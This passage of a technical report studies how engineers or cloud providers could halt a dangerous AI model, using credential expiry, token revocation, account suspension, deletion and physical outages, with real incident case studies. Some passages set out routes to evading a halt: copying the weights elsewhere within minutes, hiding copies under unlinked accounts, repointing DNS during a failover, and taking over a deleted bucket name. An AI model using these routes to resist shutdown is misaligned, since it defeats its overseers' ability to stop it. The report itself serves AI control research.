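| AWS role credentials | 15 minutes to 12 hours; 1 hour by default |
| AWS server credentials | 6 hours |
| AWS credentials that an IAM user requests | 15 minutes to 36 hours; 12 hours by default |
| AWS long-term access keys | No built-in limit |
| Entra access tokens, default | 60 to 90 minutes |
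| Entra access tokens, long-lived | 20 to 28 hours |
| Azure managed identity tokens | Around 24 hours |

### When Redshift's credentials expired

During the October 2025 outage, credentials ran out on some of the machines behind Redshift, AWS's data analysis service. A Redshift cluster is a group of servers that holds a customer's data and answers queries about it. AWS describes what happened in Northern Virginia:

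1. From 11:47 PM, queries failed because Redshift needs DynamoDB to read and write data. Most clusters were answering again by 2:21 AM.
2. On some clusters, the servers' credentials had expired and nothing had renewed them. Redshift's automation responds to this by replacing the server.
3. EC2 could not launch the replacements. The clusters stayed in a "modifying" state, in which they cannot answer queries.
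4. At 6:45 AM, engineers stopped more replacements from joining the queue.
5. The first replacements launched at 2:46 PM, almost an hour after EC2 had fully recovered. AWS restored the last cluster at 4:05 AM on October 21.

This was nearly 26 hours after AWS had repaired DynamoDB's DNS record. The expired credentials caused the damage only in combination with the freeze. If EC2 had been working, the automation would have replaced the servers as usual. The old servers might also have been able to answer queries once credentials were available again, if Redshift had left them alone.

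AWS does not report how many clusters were affected, how long their credentials lasted or whether the old servers kept running while they waited. The case therefore shows that customers lost access to their clusters, but not that computation stopped. The company could have the same problem with its model if its software replaced any server whose credentials had expired, but its engineers could avoid this by turning off automatic replacement during an outage.

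### Using AWS credentials after they expire

AWS has designed some of its own software to keep using expired server credentials. In its library for the Rust programming language, the *IMDSv2 Credentials Provider* collects credentials from the server's metadata service. If the service does not respond or returns an error, the library uses the last credentials it received. According to a comment in the code, such a failure "MUST NOT impede use of existing credentials".

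If the metadata service is instead working but returns only expired credentials, the library treats them as valid for another 10 to 15 minutes, logs a warning and then tries again. The code doesn't limit how many times this can happen. An earlier version also changed the expiry of credentials that were still valid, but Saito corrected it to extend only expired ones.

AWS's Ruby library has a similar rule and waits five to six minutes between attempts. In a discussion that Roy-Gal-Git (2025) started, a maintainer confirmed that the library deliberately uses expired credentials to cope with outages of the service that supplies them.

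This shows what the software on the server does, but the service that receives the request can still refuse it. *Add static stability support to IMDS credentials provider*, an early draft of the Rust change by ysaito1001, says the aim is to let the receiving service decide whether the request is valid. Its author closed the draft to rework it, and the current library has the same fallback.

None of these sources shows that S3, for example, would accept a server's expired credentials during an identity outage. AWS presumably expects some services to do so, since the extension would otherwise have little purpose. But Redshift's automation replaced servers whose credentials had expired. An estimate of how long the model would last therefore has to allow for services either accepting or rejecting expired credentials.

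The extension would not protect the model if the engineers withdrew the servers' permission to read storage while the permission system was working.

### How Entra's backup system reissues tokens

Microsoft instead built a second system that can issue valid tokens, and introduced it in 2021. While the main service is healthy, the backup stores a record of each successful sign-in. Microsoft's *Advancing service resilience in Azure Active Directory with its backup authentication service*, which uses Entra's former name, explains that each record is for a particular combination of user, device, application and resource.

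When a sign-in request fails unexpectedly, a gateway sends it to the backup. The backup checks evidence of an earlier sign-in, such as a browser cookie, and looks for an exact match among its records. If it finds one, it issues the token that the main service would have issued.

People can use the backup only if they have signed in with the same application and device in the last three days. It does not cover guests, people starting a new session, or anyone who has to enter a password again or whose password has changed since the last sign-in. According to Microsoft, renewals of existing sessions make up more than 90% of authentications, so up to 10% could fail immediately even with the backup working.

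Servers with managed identities have a separate backup in each region, so a fault in another region or in the wider Entra service should not stop them from renewing their tokens. Microsoft lists virtual machines and AI services among the protected parts of Azure.

Suppose the company ran its model on Azure under an identity it had registered by hand, which Microsoft calls a service principal. The backup does not cover these identities, so with default tokens the servers would lose access to other services within 90 minutes of an Entra outage. Servers with managed identities could continue. Anyone expecting an identity outage to stop the model would need to know which kind of identity the company had chosen.

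The backup also relies on old information. If access depends on a person's role, the backup uses the role from their last sign-in, and it cannot recheck whether a certificate has been revoked. The company can require stricter checks by turning off what Microsoft calls resilience defaults, but must do so before the outage. Under Microsoft's rules for existing sessions, people who had already met the sign-in requirements get new tokens whatever the setting, but those who had not get them only if the setting allows it.

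If the defaults are turned off, the backup fails closed for the people under that policy. This might keep out someone who should no longer have access to the model, but it could also lock out the engineers trying to stop the model.

### Canceling a token before it expires

A token that lasts 28 hours is useful during an outage, but it can also give a thief access after an administrator disables the stolen account. Microsoft addresses this with continuous access evaluation, which lets a service reject a token before it expires.

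Services such as Exchange and SharePoint subscribe to notices from Entra about events such as a disabled account, a changed password or an explicit order to revoke a user's access. When a program next presents a token for that account, the service refuses it and tells the program to get a new one from Entra, which checks the account again. Microsoft aims for this to happen almost immediately but warns of delays of up to 15 minutes.

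A new access policy or a change in group membership can take much longer to reach a service, up to a day, though Microsoft has reduced this to two hours in some cases. An administrator who cannot wait can revoke the affected user's sessions instead.

With continuous access evaluation, revoking a workload's tokens halts it much faster than an Entra outage would. A newly issued 28-hour token could stay usable for 28 hours if Entra failed, but for only about 15 minutes if Entra was working and sent the service a notice to refuse it. An outage could also prevent Entra from sending that notice, so anyone who planned to revoke tokens and then disable Entra would have to wait until the notices had arrived.

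Microsoft says longer token lifetimes make applications more stable without weakening security. Office 365 IT Pros writes that they "Aren't Necessarily Good" and recommends combining continuous access evaluation with a feature that ties tokens to one device. Continuous access evaluation also has uneven coverage. Exchange, Teams and SharePoint were the first services to use it, and Microsoft does not support it for guest accounts.

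These rules mainly concern people signing in to office software. Microsoft also describes continuous access evaluation for workload identities, which belong to programs. But it warns that a program using a managed identity may keep receiving a stored token with outdated permissions until that token expires, and that customers cannot force an early refresh. If the engineers withdrew the Azure model's access to storage, it might keep that access for up to a day, so deleting the servers would be quicker.

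### A serving fleet

Suppose the model's servers have credentials that last *L* hours and renew them just before they expire. If the servers started at different times, the remaining lifetimes at any moment are spread evenly between 0 and *L*. When renewals stop, the share of servers whose credentials have lapsed after *t* hours is:

share lapsed = *t*/*L*, up to a maximum of 1

If servers use six-hour credentials and cannot renew them, half the fleet's credentials will have expired after three hours and all of them after six. The first disruption to AWS's Security Token Service in October 2025 lasted 88 minutes. If no server had been able to renew during that time, about 24% of credentials would have expired (1.47 hours / 6 hours). AWS reported errors and delays rather than a complete failure, so the real share was probably lower.

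If every server gets *E* extra hours, the whole process starts *E* hours later, so the share is zero until then and (*t* − *E*)/*L* after that. For example, *E* is 24 if a region can issue new credentials for 24 hours after losing contact with the others.

| Hours after the failure | Default Entra tokens | 6-hour AWS credentials | 28-hour Entra tokens | 6-hour AWS credentials, with 24 more hours of renewals |
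|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 11% | 0% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 21% | 0% |
| 24 | 100% | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| 27 | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The Entra columns leave out the backup system. The 80% in the first row is 60 minutes divided by the average token lifetime of 75 minutes. All the default tokens have expired by 90 minutes.

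The effect of the fallback in AWS's libraries is less predictable because it depends on whether the receiving services accept expired credentials. If they do, *E* has no fixed limit and nobody loses access. If they don't, *E* is zero and the original formula applies. Most of the uncertainty about an AWS fleet comes from not knowing which is true.

Users might not notice the first lapses, because a fleet with spare capacity can lose some servers. A workload that needs six servers and runs nine can lose a third of them, which would take two hours if credentials last six hours. The company's fleet in Oregon and Ireland has twice the capacity it needs, so it could lose half, which would take three hours. But renewals would have to fail in both regions at once, and each region has its own copy of the identity data. If only Ireland's service failed, Oregon could handle the full load indefinitely.

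The assumption that credentials expire evenly may be wrong. If the company had launched every server at noon and renewals failed at 2 PM, all the credentials would lapse at 6 PM. Microsoft gives credentials random lifetimes, which makes such bunching less likely.

A server can also keep answering questions after its credentials lapse if it has the model in memory and needs nothing else to answer. Such a server might use its credentials only when it starts. A server that looks up each user's account in a cloud database will probably fail at the first question after the lapse.

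### A training run during a freeze

Training a large model is different because thousands of machines work on the same calculation. They exchange results over their own network and may need few cloud services from one minute to the next. But a fault in one machine can interrupt all of them, and the run then restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its progress. A freeze becomes a problem if the restart needs a new machine.

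Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models gives a rate for such faults. One training run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, the chips that do the calculations. That is 7.8 a day, or one about every three hours. AWS had trouble launching servers for 14 hours in October 2025, and a run of that size would expect 4.5 interruptions in that time:

419/54 × 14/24 ≈ 4.5

AWS says some launches succeeded from 5:28 AM, less than six hours after the trouble began, though launch failures lasted 14 hours in all. By 5:28 AM the run would have had about 1.8 interruptions.

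Whether the run survives depends on how many faults need a replacement machine and how many spare machines the company already has running. A software crash may need only a restart, while a broken GPU usually means moving the work elsewhere. Let *q* be the share of interruptions that need a replacement. The expected number of replacements in 14 hours is then *m* = 4.5*q*. If faults occur independently and at a constant rate, the chance that *k* spare machines are enough is:

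*P* = Σ *e*⁻ᵐ*m*ⁱ/*i*!, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*

| Spare machines | If every fault needs a replacement | If half do | If a tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% | 64% |
| 2 | 17% | 61% | 99% |
| 4 | 53% | 92% | More than 99% |
| 8 | 96% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

With eight GPUs in each machine, the run uses 2,048 machines, and eight spares add only 0.4%. A company that expected a freeze could therefore protect a run cheaply. It could do without spares if its software could continue the run on slightly fewer machines.

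The calculation assumes that rented machines fail as often as Meta's, though newer chips may fail at a different rate. It also assumes that each replacement uses up one spare, that no broken machine returns to service during the freeze, and that machines can restart. In October 2025, a machine whose lease had expired could not make some changes to the servers it hosted, so even a fault that needed only a reboot might have been harder to fix.

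Losing the identity service as well would make the run much more fragile. Suppose every machine has to read part of the checkpoint from cloud storage before the run can restart, and that storage refuses expired credentials. The *t*/*L* formula is misleading in this case, because one machine with expired credentials is enough to block the restart. If 2,048 machines hold six-hour credentials with evenly spread expiry times, one expires about every 10 seconds. The run would continue until its next interruption, in about three hours on average, but could not then restart. If the company kept recent checkpoints on the machines' own disks, losing the identity service would not block the restart.

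Smaller workloads have far fewer faults. At Meta's rate, one machine with eight GPUs would run for about 264 days between interruptions. A single machine would probably last longer than this, because some of Meta's interruptions came from software or from the network connecting the machines.

A model that fits on one machine and works only with local data could therefore keep computing for months without identity, DNS or metadata services. People might be unable to reach it by name, and it could not fetch new files or use tools elsewhere that required valid credentials. It would stop when it finished its task, the machine broke down, or someone shut the machine down or cut its power.

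## Suspended accounts, deleted subscriptions and bombed data centers

A machine that could compute for months without identity services or DNS may stop within minutes if the provider suspends the customer's account, the record under which the customer rents servers, storage and other services. One AWS account can own servers in both Oregon and Ireland, so the company's two copies of the model may belong to the same account. AWS could suspend that account without disabling a service that other customers need.

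Providers have cut off customers by deliberate decision, by automated rule and by mistake. In 2026, drone strikes also put much of two AWS regions out of service.

### An automated suspension at Google

Railway runs programs and databases for more than three million users, on machines that it owns or rents from Google Cloud and AWS. On May 19, 2026, an automated Google system suspended Railway's production account. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, give Railway's timeline in UTC:

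1. At 22:10, Railway's monitoring detected failures, and a minute later users could not log in.
2. At 22:19, Railway's engineers found that Google had suspended the account.
3. At 22:29, Google restored access to the account. The servers that Railway rented from Google remained stopped, and Railway could not reach their disks.
4. At 22:35, Railway's network began to lose track of programs on AWS and on Railway's own machines.
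5. By 23:54, all the disks were ready, but the servers did not begin to recover until 01:30.
6. By about 04:00, Railway's dashboard and API were working again. Railway puts the end of the outage at about 06:14.

The suspension shut down servers that were running, which none of the worldwide outages at Google, Microsoft or Facebook is known to have done. Google reversed the suspension within minutes, but that did not restart anything. The disks, the network and the servers each needed separate recovery, and Railway's dashboard and API took another five and a half hours to come back.

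Railway's programs on AWS and on its own machines kept running, but users could not reach them. The system that tells Railway's network where to find each program ran only on Google. The network at first used stored routes, which began to expire after about 15 minutes, although Khanduri and De Arkland also write that the network kept operating for an hour. Railway had spread its work over three sets of machines but still needed one Google account to connect users to all of them.

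Railway calls the suspension incorrect and says Google did not contact any customers individually beforehand. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Google had found a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had warned the affected users. Google has not publicly explained why it suspended Railway, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026).

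Railway's users could not retrieve their backups during the outage, and one business customer made an emergency move to Azure. Railway now plans to use Google only as a backup. InfoQ points out that running in several zones or regions does not protect against an account suspension. The company's copy of the model in Ireland would not help if AWS suspended the account that owned both copies.

### Parler, Nayara Energy and an Israeli military unit

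In three other cases, people at the provider decided to cut off a particular customer.

Parler was a social network popular with American conservatives. On January 9, 2021, three days after the riot at the US Capitol, AWS told Parler that it would suspend the account at 11:59 PM the next day. AWS said Parler had broken its acceptable use rules by failing to control posts that encouraged violence. Parler acknowledged a backlog of about 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. AWS suspended its services on the night of January 10 and Parler "went dark", according to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021).

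Parler asked the court to make AWS restore its service, arguing that the contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach. The court refused on January 21, because another clause let AWS suspend "any portion or all" of its services as soon as it gave notice. AWS could therefore have suspended only some of the services Parler used, but it suspended them all. *Parler loses early legal battle* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reports that on the day of the ruling, Parler still had only a minimal web presence through a Russian-owned service.

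On July 18, 2025, the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, which runs India's third-largest refinery and is 49.13% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. Four days later Microsoft suspended its services to Nayara, and employees lost their Outlook email and Teams accounts, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara switched to the Indian email provider Rediff, which could carry new messages but not retrieve old ones from Microsoft's cloud.

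Nayara sued in Delhi. According to Bar & Bench, it argued that the suspension had no basis in Indian law or in its contract, and that Microsoft had denied it access to its own data. Microsoft restored service two days after the court issued a notice, before the scheduled hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). The interruption lasted about eight days.

The refinery kept running during the dispute, but at a reduced rate. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes the reduction to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, both consequences of the sanctions. Losing Microsoft's services locked employees out of their email and files, but there is no sign that it stopped any industrial equipment.

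Microsoft took a narrower step in September 2025, when it disabled "specified" subscriptions belonging to Israel's defense ministry, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for the country. The Guardian had reported on August 6 that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

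Smith wrote that Microsoft did not look at the ministry's stored content, because it protects customers' privacy. Reviewers instead used Microsoft's business records, including financial statements and messages. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain.

The decision came about seven weeks after the article. The unit, known as Unit 8200, seemed to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of publication, according to The Guardian's finding, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to AWS. Microsoft could still stop the unit from using the disabled services, but the article had given the unit time to save its data.

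### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025, President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague. The Associated Press later reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that Khan had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft denied cutting off the court: "At no point did Microsoft cease or suspend its services to the ICC." But it also said it had been in touch with the court about the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official".

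In both accounts, therefore, Khan lost access to Microsoft's services, but they differ on who was responsible. In February 2026, Microsoft's Hugh Milward told British members of Parliament that the ICC had made the decision. He compared it to Parliament's own IT staff deciding who may use a parliamentary email account, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Microsoft later apologized for an inaccuracy and asked Parliament to correct the record, according to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, a digest of an article in The Register. The correction weakens Milward's testimony but does not show that Microsoft disconnected Khan on its own.

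The dispute widened to the whole court in 2026. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reported in September that the Dutch cloud and email provider ProcoliX had dropped its contracts with the ICC. Three days later, Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had also stopped working with the court, but this is unconfirmed.

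On October 9, the United States imposed sanctions on the ICC as an institution and gave it a six-month ultimatum, according to *US sanctions against the ICC* (Anderson, 2026). The US Treasury issued an exemption the same day. It lets American IT companies keep supplying and maintaining the court's business software and has no end date, according to Sputnik's *媒体：国际刑事法院尽管遭受制裁仍能继续与美国IT公司合作* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it was relaying a report from the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant. If the report is correct, the US government chose to leave the court's software running while banning most other dealings with the court.

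The court had already decided to replace Microsoft's products. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar at the University of Reading, warned that it might still depend on Microsoft after the switch, because it manages evidence on a platform it runs in partnership with the company.

### UniSuper's deleted private cloud

UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members, lost much of its computing in May 2024 because of a mistake at Google. It rented a "private cloud", a group of machines set aside for one customer, through a Google service that runs VMware software. The private cloud held hundreds of virtual machines, along with databases and applications.

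Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024) traces the deletion to early 2023, when Google's staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one field blank. The tool filled it with a default that nobody knew about, a one-year term, after which Google's system automatically deleted the private cloud. UniSuper received no warning because Google sends one only when a customer asks for a deletion.

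The two published accounts differ on how far the deletion reached. On May 8, UniSuper (2024) and Google said in a joint statement that UniSuper had copies in two "geographies" to protect against outages, and that the deletion removed both. Google's later account describes one private cloud in one region, spread over two zones. UniSuper's other private clouds were unaffected.

The later version is probably right, because it is more specific and UniSuper now refers readers to it on its website as a clarification. Google did, however, have a commercial reason to emphasize how little was lost. The case is therefore weak evidence that a deletion can cross regions, but it does show that keeping two copies in separate places does not protect against deletion if both belong to the same object.

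The accounts also differ on which backups helped. The joint statement mentions only those that UniSuper kept with another provider. Google writes that backups in its own storage service in the same region survived and, along with another company's backup software, helped with the recovery. The teams worked around the clock for several days to rebuild the network, the security settings and the applications. IT Brew (2024) reports that UniSuper had fully restored its services by May 15.

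If the company's engineers deleted the servers running their model but left a copy of the model in storage, someone with access to that copy could likewise start it again. Deleting the servers stops the computation, but a deletion command prevents a restart only if it covers every copy of the model.

### Drone strikes on two AWS regions

In early March 2026, at the start of the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby strike also damaged a site in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

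AWS at first said only that "objects" had caused sparks and a fire at one of the UAE sites. The Stack reports that the local fire department shut off the power and the backup generators there. A second zone also lost power, and the third had connectivity problems. The strikes also damaged buildings, and water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

Even so, AWS later said that some workloads in the UAE region continued "to function normally", though the region could not reliably support customers' applications, according to Developing Telecoms' *AWS says restoring UAE and Bahrain cloud regions will ‘take several months’*. Haranas reports that drone activity disrupted AWS's sites in the area again a few weeks after the first strikes.

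Bahrain eventually fared worse. MongoDB, which runs databases for customers on AWS, reported in its status notice *Impaired Cluster Operations* that workloads there were down and that nobody could change them, move them to another region or restore them from a backup. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) explains that the damage reached several zones, more than AWS designs its regional services to withstand.

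On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the three UAE zones. StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage* reproduces the notice, in which AWS says it is still trying to recover resources in the other two. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that data held only in Bahrain cannot be recovered either. AWS said most customers had resumed operations in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

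One of them was EnterpriseAM, a news publisher, which moved its website to another AWS region and manually restored missing data from its local systems. It reports that the delivery apps Careem and Talabat, the trading app Sarwa and other businesses also had outages or poor performance before they recovered. None of these businesses had an obvious connection to the US military. Whoever launched the drones could target a building but not particular customers' servers inside it.

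The strikes caused the most lasting damage of any case here, yet the reports describe no failures in distant regions. The company's model in Oregon and Ireland would have kept running as usual. To halt it by force, someone would have to disable the right data centers in both places. Even a strike on Northern Virginia would probably freeze other regions rather than stop them.

### What an order can single out

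The suspensions and the deletion each affected all or part of what one customer used, except that Google's automated sweep also affected many other accounts.

| Case | Target | What the customer lost | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, 2026 | One account at Google | All its servers at Google, then access to its programs elsewhere | Programs on AWS and Railway's own machines, though users could not reach them |
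| Parler, 2021 | One account at AWS | Its whole site | Service to other AWS customers |
| Nayara, 2025 | One company's Microsoft services | Email, messaging and stored data | The refinery |
| Israeli unit, 2025 | Certain Azure subscriptions | Some storage and AI services | Microsoft's other work for Israel |
| Karim Khan, 2025 | One person's account | Email | The court's other Microsoft services |
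| UniSuper, 2024 | One private cloud | Hundreds of virtual machines in two zones | Its other private clouds and its backups |
| AWS strikes, 2026 | Buildings in two regions | Servers and data of many unrelated customers | Other AWS regions |

An order to suspend the company's account could stop its model in both regions without affecting anyone else's servers. An outage of Ireland's identity service could not be this selective, because every customer there relies on it. Suspending the account would also go further than canceling the model's tokens, which leaves its servers running.

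The evidence that such orders work across regions is less direct than the evidence that they are selective. Khanduri and De Arkland write that Railway lost everything it ran on Google, but they do not list the Google regions, and the court's order does not identify Parler's. The conclusion that such orders work across regions depends mainly on how accounts work. One account can own servers in many regions, and the clause that the court quoted let AWS suspend all of a customer's services at once.

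Suspending an account can also stop more than the intended workload. If someone ran a dangerous model through a platform like Railway, the model would share the platform's Google account with other people's programs. Google could suspend the account and cut off all of them, or ask Railway to remove the one program. If a company used separate accounts for Oregon and Ireland, its provider would have to suspend both, and any other provider hosting a copy would have to order its own shutdown.

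The provider also has to identify the right account. Google's automated system suspended Railway's account, wrongly in Railway's view, and Microsoft relied partly on journalists for information because it would not inspect a customer's files. A provider might not be able to tell a model doing something dangerous from any other heavy user of servers unless the company reported it or the provider had another source of information.

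Warning the customer first makes mistakes less likely but gives the customer time to move. Parler had at least a day. Suppose the model's files take up one terabyte, roughly a trillion parameters at one byte each. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, copying them would take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes:

8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

The copy would still need suitable machines to run on, which could be much harder to obtain than the files. Railway says it had no warning, and it lost its Google servers before it could respond.

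These customers were organizations, not AI systems trying to stay running. They responded with lawsuits, complaints and emergency moves, and most wanted the same provider to restore their service. Unit 8200 came closest to evading a cut-off, by moving its data before Microsoft acted. An AI system that expected a suspension might do the same, or place copies under accounts that the provider did not connect with the first one. Suspending the original account would then leave those copies running.

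## Which central dependencies providers are removing

A provider can suspend an account or withdraw a permission only while the systems that carry out such orders are working. Since the December 2021 outage, providers have given some of these systems a backup in another region, moved others into the regions where customers' servers run, and made some checks less likely to block legitimate requests. A backup control plane makes an outage less useful for halting a workload, but can make revoking access more reliable. Other measures slow down every settings change, including orders to revoke access.

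In the table, "weaker" means that a change makes the method less likely to stop or disconnect a workload.

| Change | Date | On by default | Halt by outage | Halt by command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS issues temporary credentials in the workload's own region | April 2025 | Yes, in most regions | Weaker | Little change |
| Google lets requests through when a metadata check fails | Promised June 2025 | – | Weaker | Possibly weaker |
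| Google copies global data gradually | Promised June 2025 | – | Weaker | Slower |
| Microsoft tests Front Door settings more thoroughly | From October 2025 | Yes | Weaker | Possibly slower |
| AWS moves DNS changes to Oregon in an emergency | November 2025 | No | Little change | More dependable |
| Cloudflare releases settings gradually | Announced December 2025 | Yes | Weaker | Slower |
| AWS opens a separate European cloud | January 2026 | No | Weaker | Weaker, because it needs a separate order |
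| AWS copies sign-in data to several regions | February 2026 | No | Little change | More dependable |
| AWS offers regional bucket names | March 2026 | No | Little change | Possibly more dependable |
| AWS runs Claude in customers' data centers | December 2026 | No | Possibly weaker | The customer can also cut the power |

### Temporary credentials and DNS at AWS

Programs can request temporary AWS credentials through a single global address. AWS (2025) announced on April 18, 2025 that it would handle these requests in the region where the workload runs. Until then, servers in Northern Virginia had handled all of them. A program in Oregon that used the global address and the default one-hour credentials could have lost access to its storage within an hour of a failure in Northern Virginia, even if everything in Oregon was working.

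This change makes it harder to halt a workload through an outage, and customers got it without doing anything. AWS also scheduled its software development kits to start using a regional address by default on July 31, 2025. It postponed a change to how programs retry failed requests, planned for the same day, because of "potential concerns".

Some requests can still go to Northern Virginia because AWS will not extend the change to regions that customers must enable themselves. The routing also depends on which DNS resolver a program uses, so a company that runs its own resolvers would need to check where its requests go.

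The October 2025 outage came six months after the change. AWS reported trouble with temporary credentials in Northern Virginia but did not list it among the effects on other regions. The omission is consistent with the change having worked, though the list may have been incomplete.

A month after that outage, AWS introduced accelerated recovery, which lets customers edit DNS records when Northern Virginia is down. The Stack connected it with the outage, while AWS's *Amazon Route 53 launches Accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records* attributes it to requests from banks and other regulated businesses. Route 53 keeps a copy of the customer's public zone, the set of records for a domain name, in Oregon and sends change requests there if Northern Virginia is unavailable for an extended period.

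With accelerated recovery, AWS aims to let customers change their public DNS records again within about 60 minutes of detecting a failure, according to its *Enabling accelerated recovery for managing public DNS records*. In December 2021, customers could not change their records for seven hours. With this feature, they might have been able to resume about an hour after AWS detected the failure.

The feature is free but off by default. Turning it on can take several hours, and customers cannot do so once a failover has happened. It does not cover private zones, which hold names that only a company's own network can look up. During a failover, Route 53 accepts only 13 kinds of request, so engineers can list and edit records but cannot create or delete a zone.

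An order given just before the failover can also get lost. Suppose the engineers remove the model's name from DNS as Northern Virginia begins to fail:

1. The control plane in Northern Virginia accepts the change and gives it an identification number.
2. The failure prevents the change from reaching Oregon. If the engineers check its status, the answer may be "pending".
3. Route 53 switches to the copy in Oregon, which still contains the model's name.
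4. The engineers check again, and Route 53 replies that no such change exists. They have to submit it a second time.

Engineers who skipped the last check could believe they had disconnected the model while users were still reaching it. AWS announces on its health dashboard when a failover has ended, and advises customers to resubmit any stranded changes before continuing.

Accelerated recovery does little to keep the model running through an outage, because Route 53 already kept answering lookups when its control plane failed. It mainly helps people who want to change DNS records during an outage. Engineers could use it to disconnect the model, but anyone else who controlled the records could use it to point the model's domain name at a new copy.

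### Sign-in and bucket names

Lockouts were one of the few effects of the October 2025 outage that reached customers in other regions. Since February 2026, a company can copy its Identity Center data, including employees' identities, permissions and sessions, from a primary region to others. If Identity Center fails in the primary region, employees can sign in through another region and use the permissions they already had.

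AWS requires the company to use an outside sign-in provider, such as Okta or Microsoft Entra, and to manage its own encryption key and copy it to each region. The sign-in provider should also be able to send people to more than one AWS address, which Google Workspace cannot do. At launch, the option covered the 17 commercial regions that are on by default. It would not help if the outside provider failed, so AWS suggests preparing emergency access.

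The model's servers do not sign in through Identity Center, so an outage of it would not have stopped them before this change either. But the company could now keep its primary copy of Identity Center in Oregon and a second in Ireland, and its engineers could still sign in and delete servers if Oregon's sign-in service failed. Administrators can change permissions only in the primary region, but they can revoke a user's session from any region that has a copy. During an outage, this might help them cut off an employee who was trying to keep the model running, though revoking the session would not affect the servers.

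There is weaker evidence that AWS has removed the central dependency for S3 bucket names. AWS's *Amazon S3 introduces account regional namespaces for general purpose buckets* (2026) describes new names that include the customer's account number and region. It presents them as a way to avoid searching for an unused name, not as protection against an outage. AWS describes these names as a reserved part of the global namespace, so it may still check them in Northern Virginia.

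The old kind of bucket name remains the default, and the new kind is not available in Bahrain or the United Arab Emirates. Companies can write a policy that requires their staff to use the new kind for new buckets.

Regional bucket names also make deleting a workload's files a more reliable way to halt it. When a customer deletes a bucket with an ordinary name, another customer can create one with the same name and receive requests meant for the old one. If the engineers deleted the bucket from which the model's servers load their files, someone with another AWS account could take the name and put a copy of the model there, and a restarted server might load it if its permissions allowed. No other account could take a regional name.

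### The identity control plane is still in one region

In September 2026, AWS's documentation still described a single IAM control plane in Northern Virginia for all commercial regions. The control planes for closing accounts and changing company-wide policies are there too. Halting a workload by withdrawing its permissions therefore depends on that region.

Reports from re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, in December 2026 do not mention a second identity control plane. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up*, gives prominence to a new chip, an open-weight model, the Bedrock AI platform and partner programs. AWS did announce new ways to control AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) describes three that could help with a halt by command:

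- IAM for Agents gives every agent, and every agent working under it, its own identity and credentials. An administrator could then withdraw one agent's access without affecting the others.
- Bedrock Gateway lets a company set a spending limit for a user, group or role. Once spending reaches the limit, requests stop before they reach a model.
- AWS's security service Continuum can now look for agents that are running in a customer's systems. A company cannot revoke the access of an agent it does not know about.

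The gateway is available only to selected customers, and KBY Technologies could not determine how the new agent identities relate to existing IAM roles. If AWS stores the agent identities' permissions the same way, revoking those permissions will also depend on Northern Virginia.

By lowering a limit in the gateway below what an agent had already spent, an administrator could presumably stop an agent that relied on Bedrock for every decision. The company's model would not be affected, because it runs on servers the company rents and does not send requests through Bedrock. If AWS makes the gateway fail closed, it could also become another shared service whose failure cuts users off.

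### Google's promises after June 2025

In its incident report on the June 2025 outage, which Ventrata reproduced, Google promised to divide Service Control, the system that failed, into separate parts that fail open, so that requests can continue if one of its checks breaks. Google also promised to examine every system that uses globally copied data and make sure that changes spread in stages, with time to find problems. It gave no deadlines, and it is unclear how much of this work is finished.

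If Service Control failed open, as promised, disabling it on purpose would be a much less effective way to halt a workload. Many of the requests that failed in June 2025 would have gone through under that design.

Letting checks fail open could also make some halt commands less reliable. If the company's engineers halted a model by disabling its billing, and the metadata check that enforces this then failed open, requests from the model's servers might start to succeed again. Google could avoid this by letting only quota checks fail open, but its report does not list which checks the promise covers.

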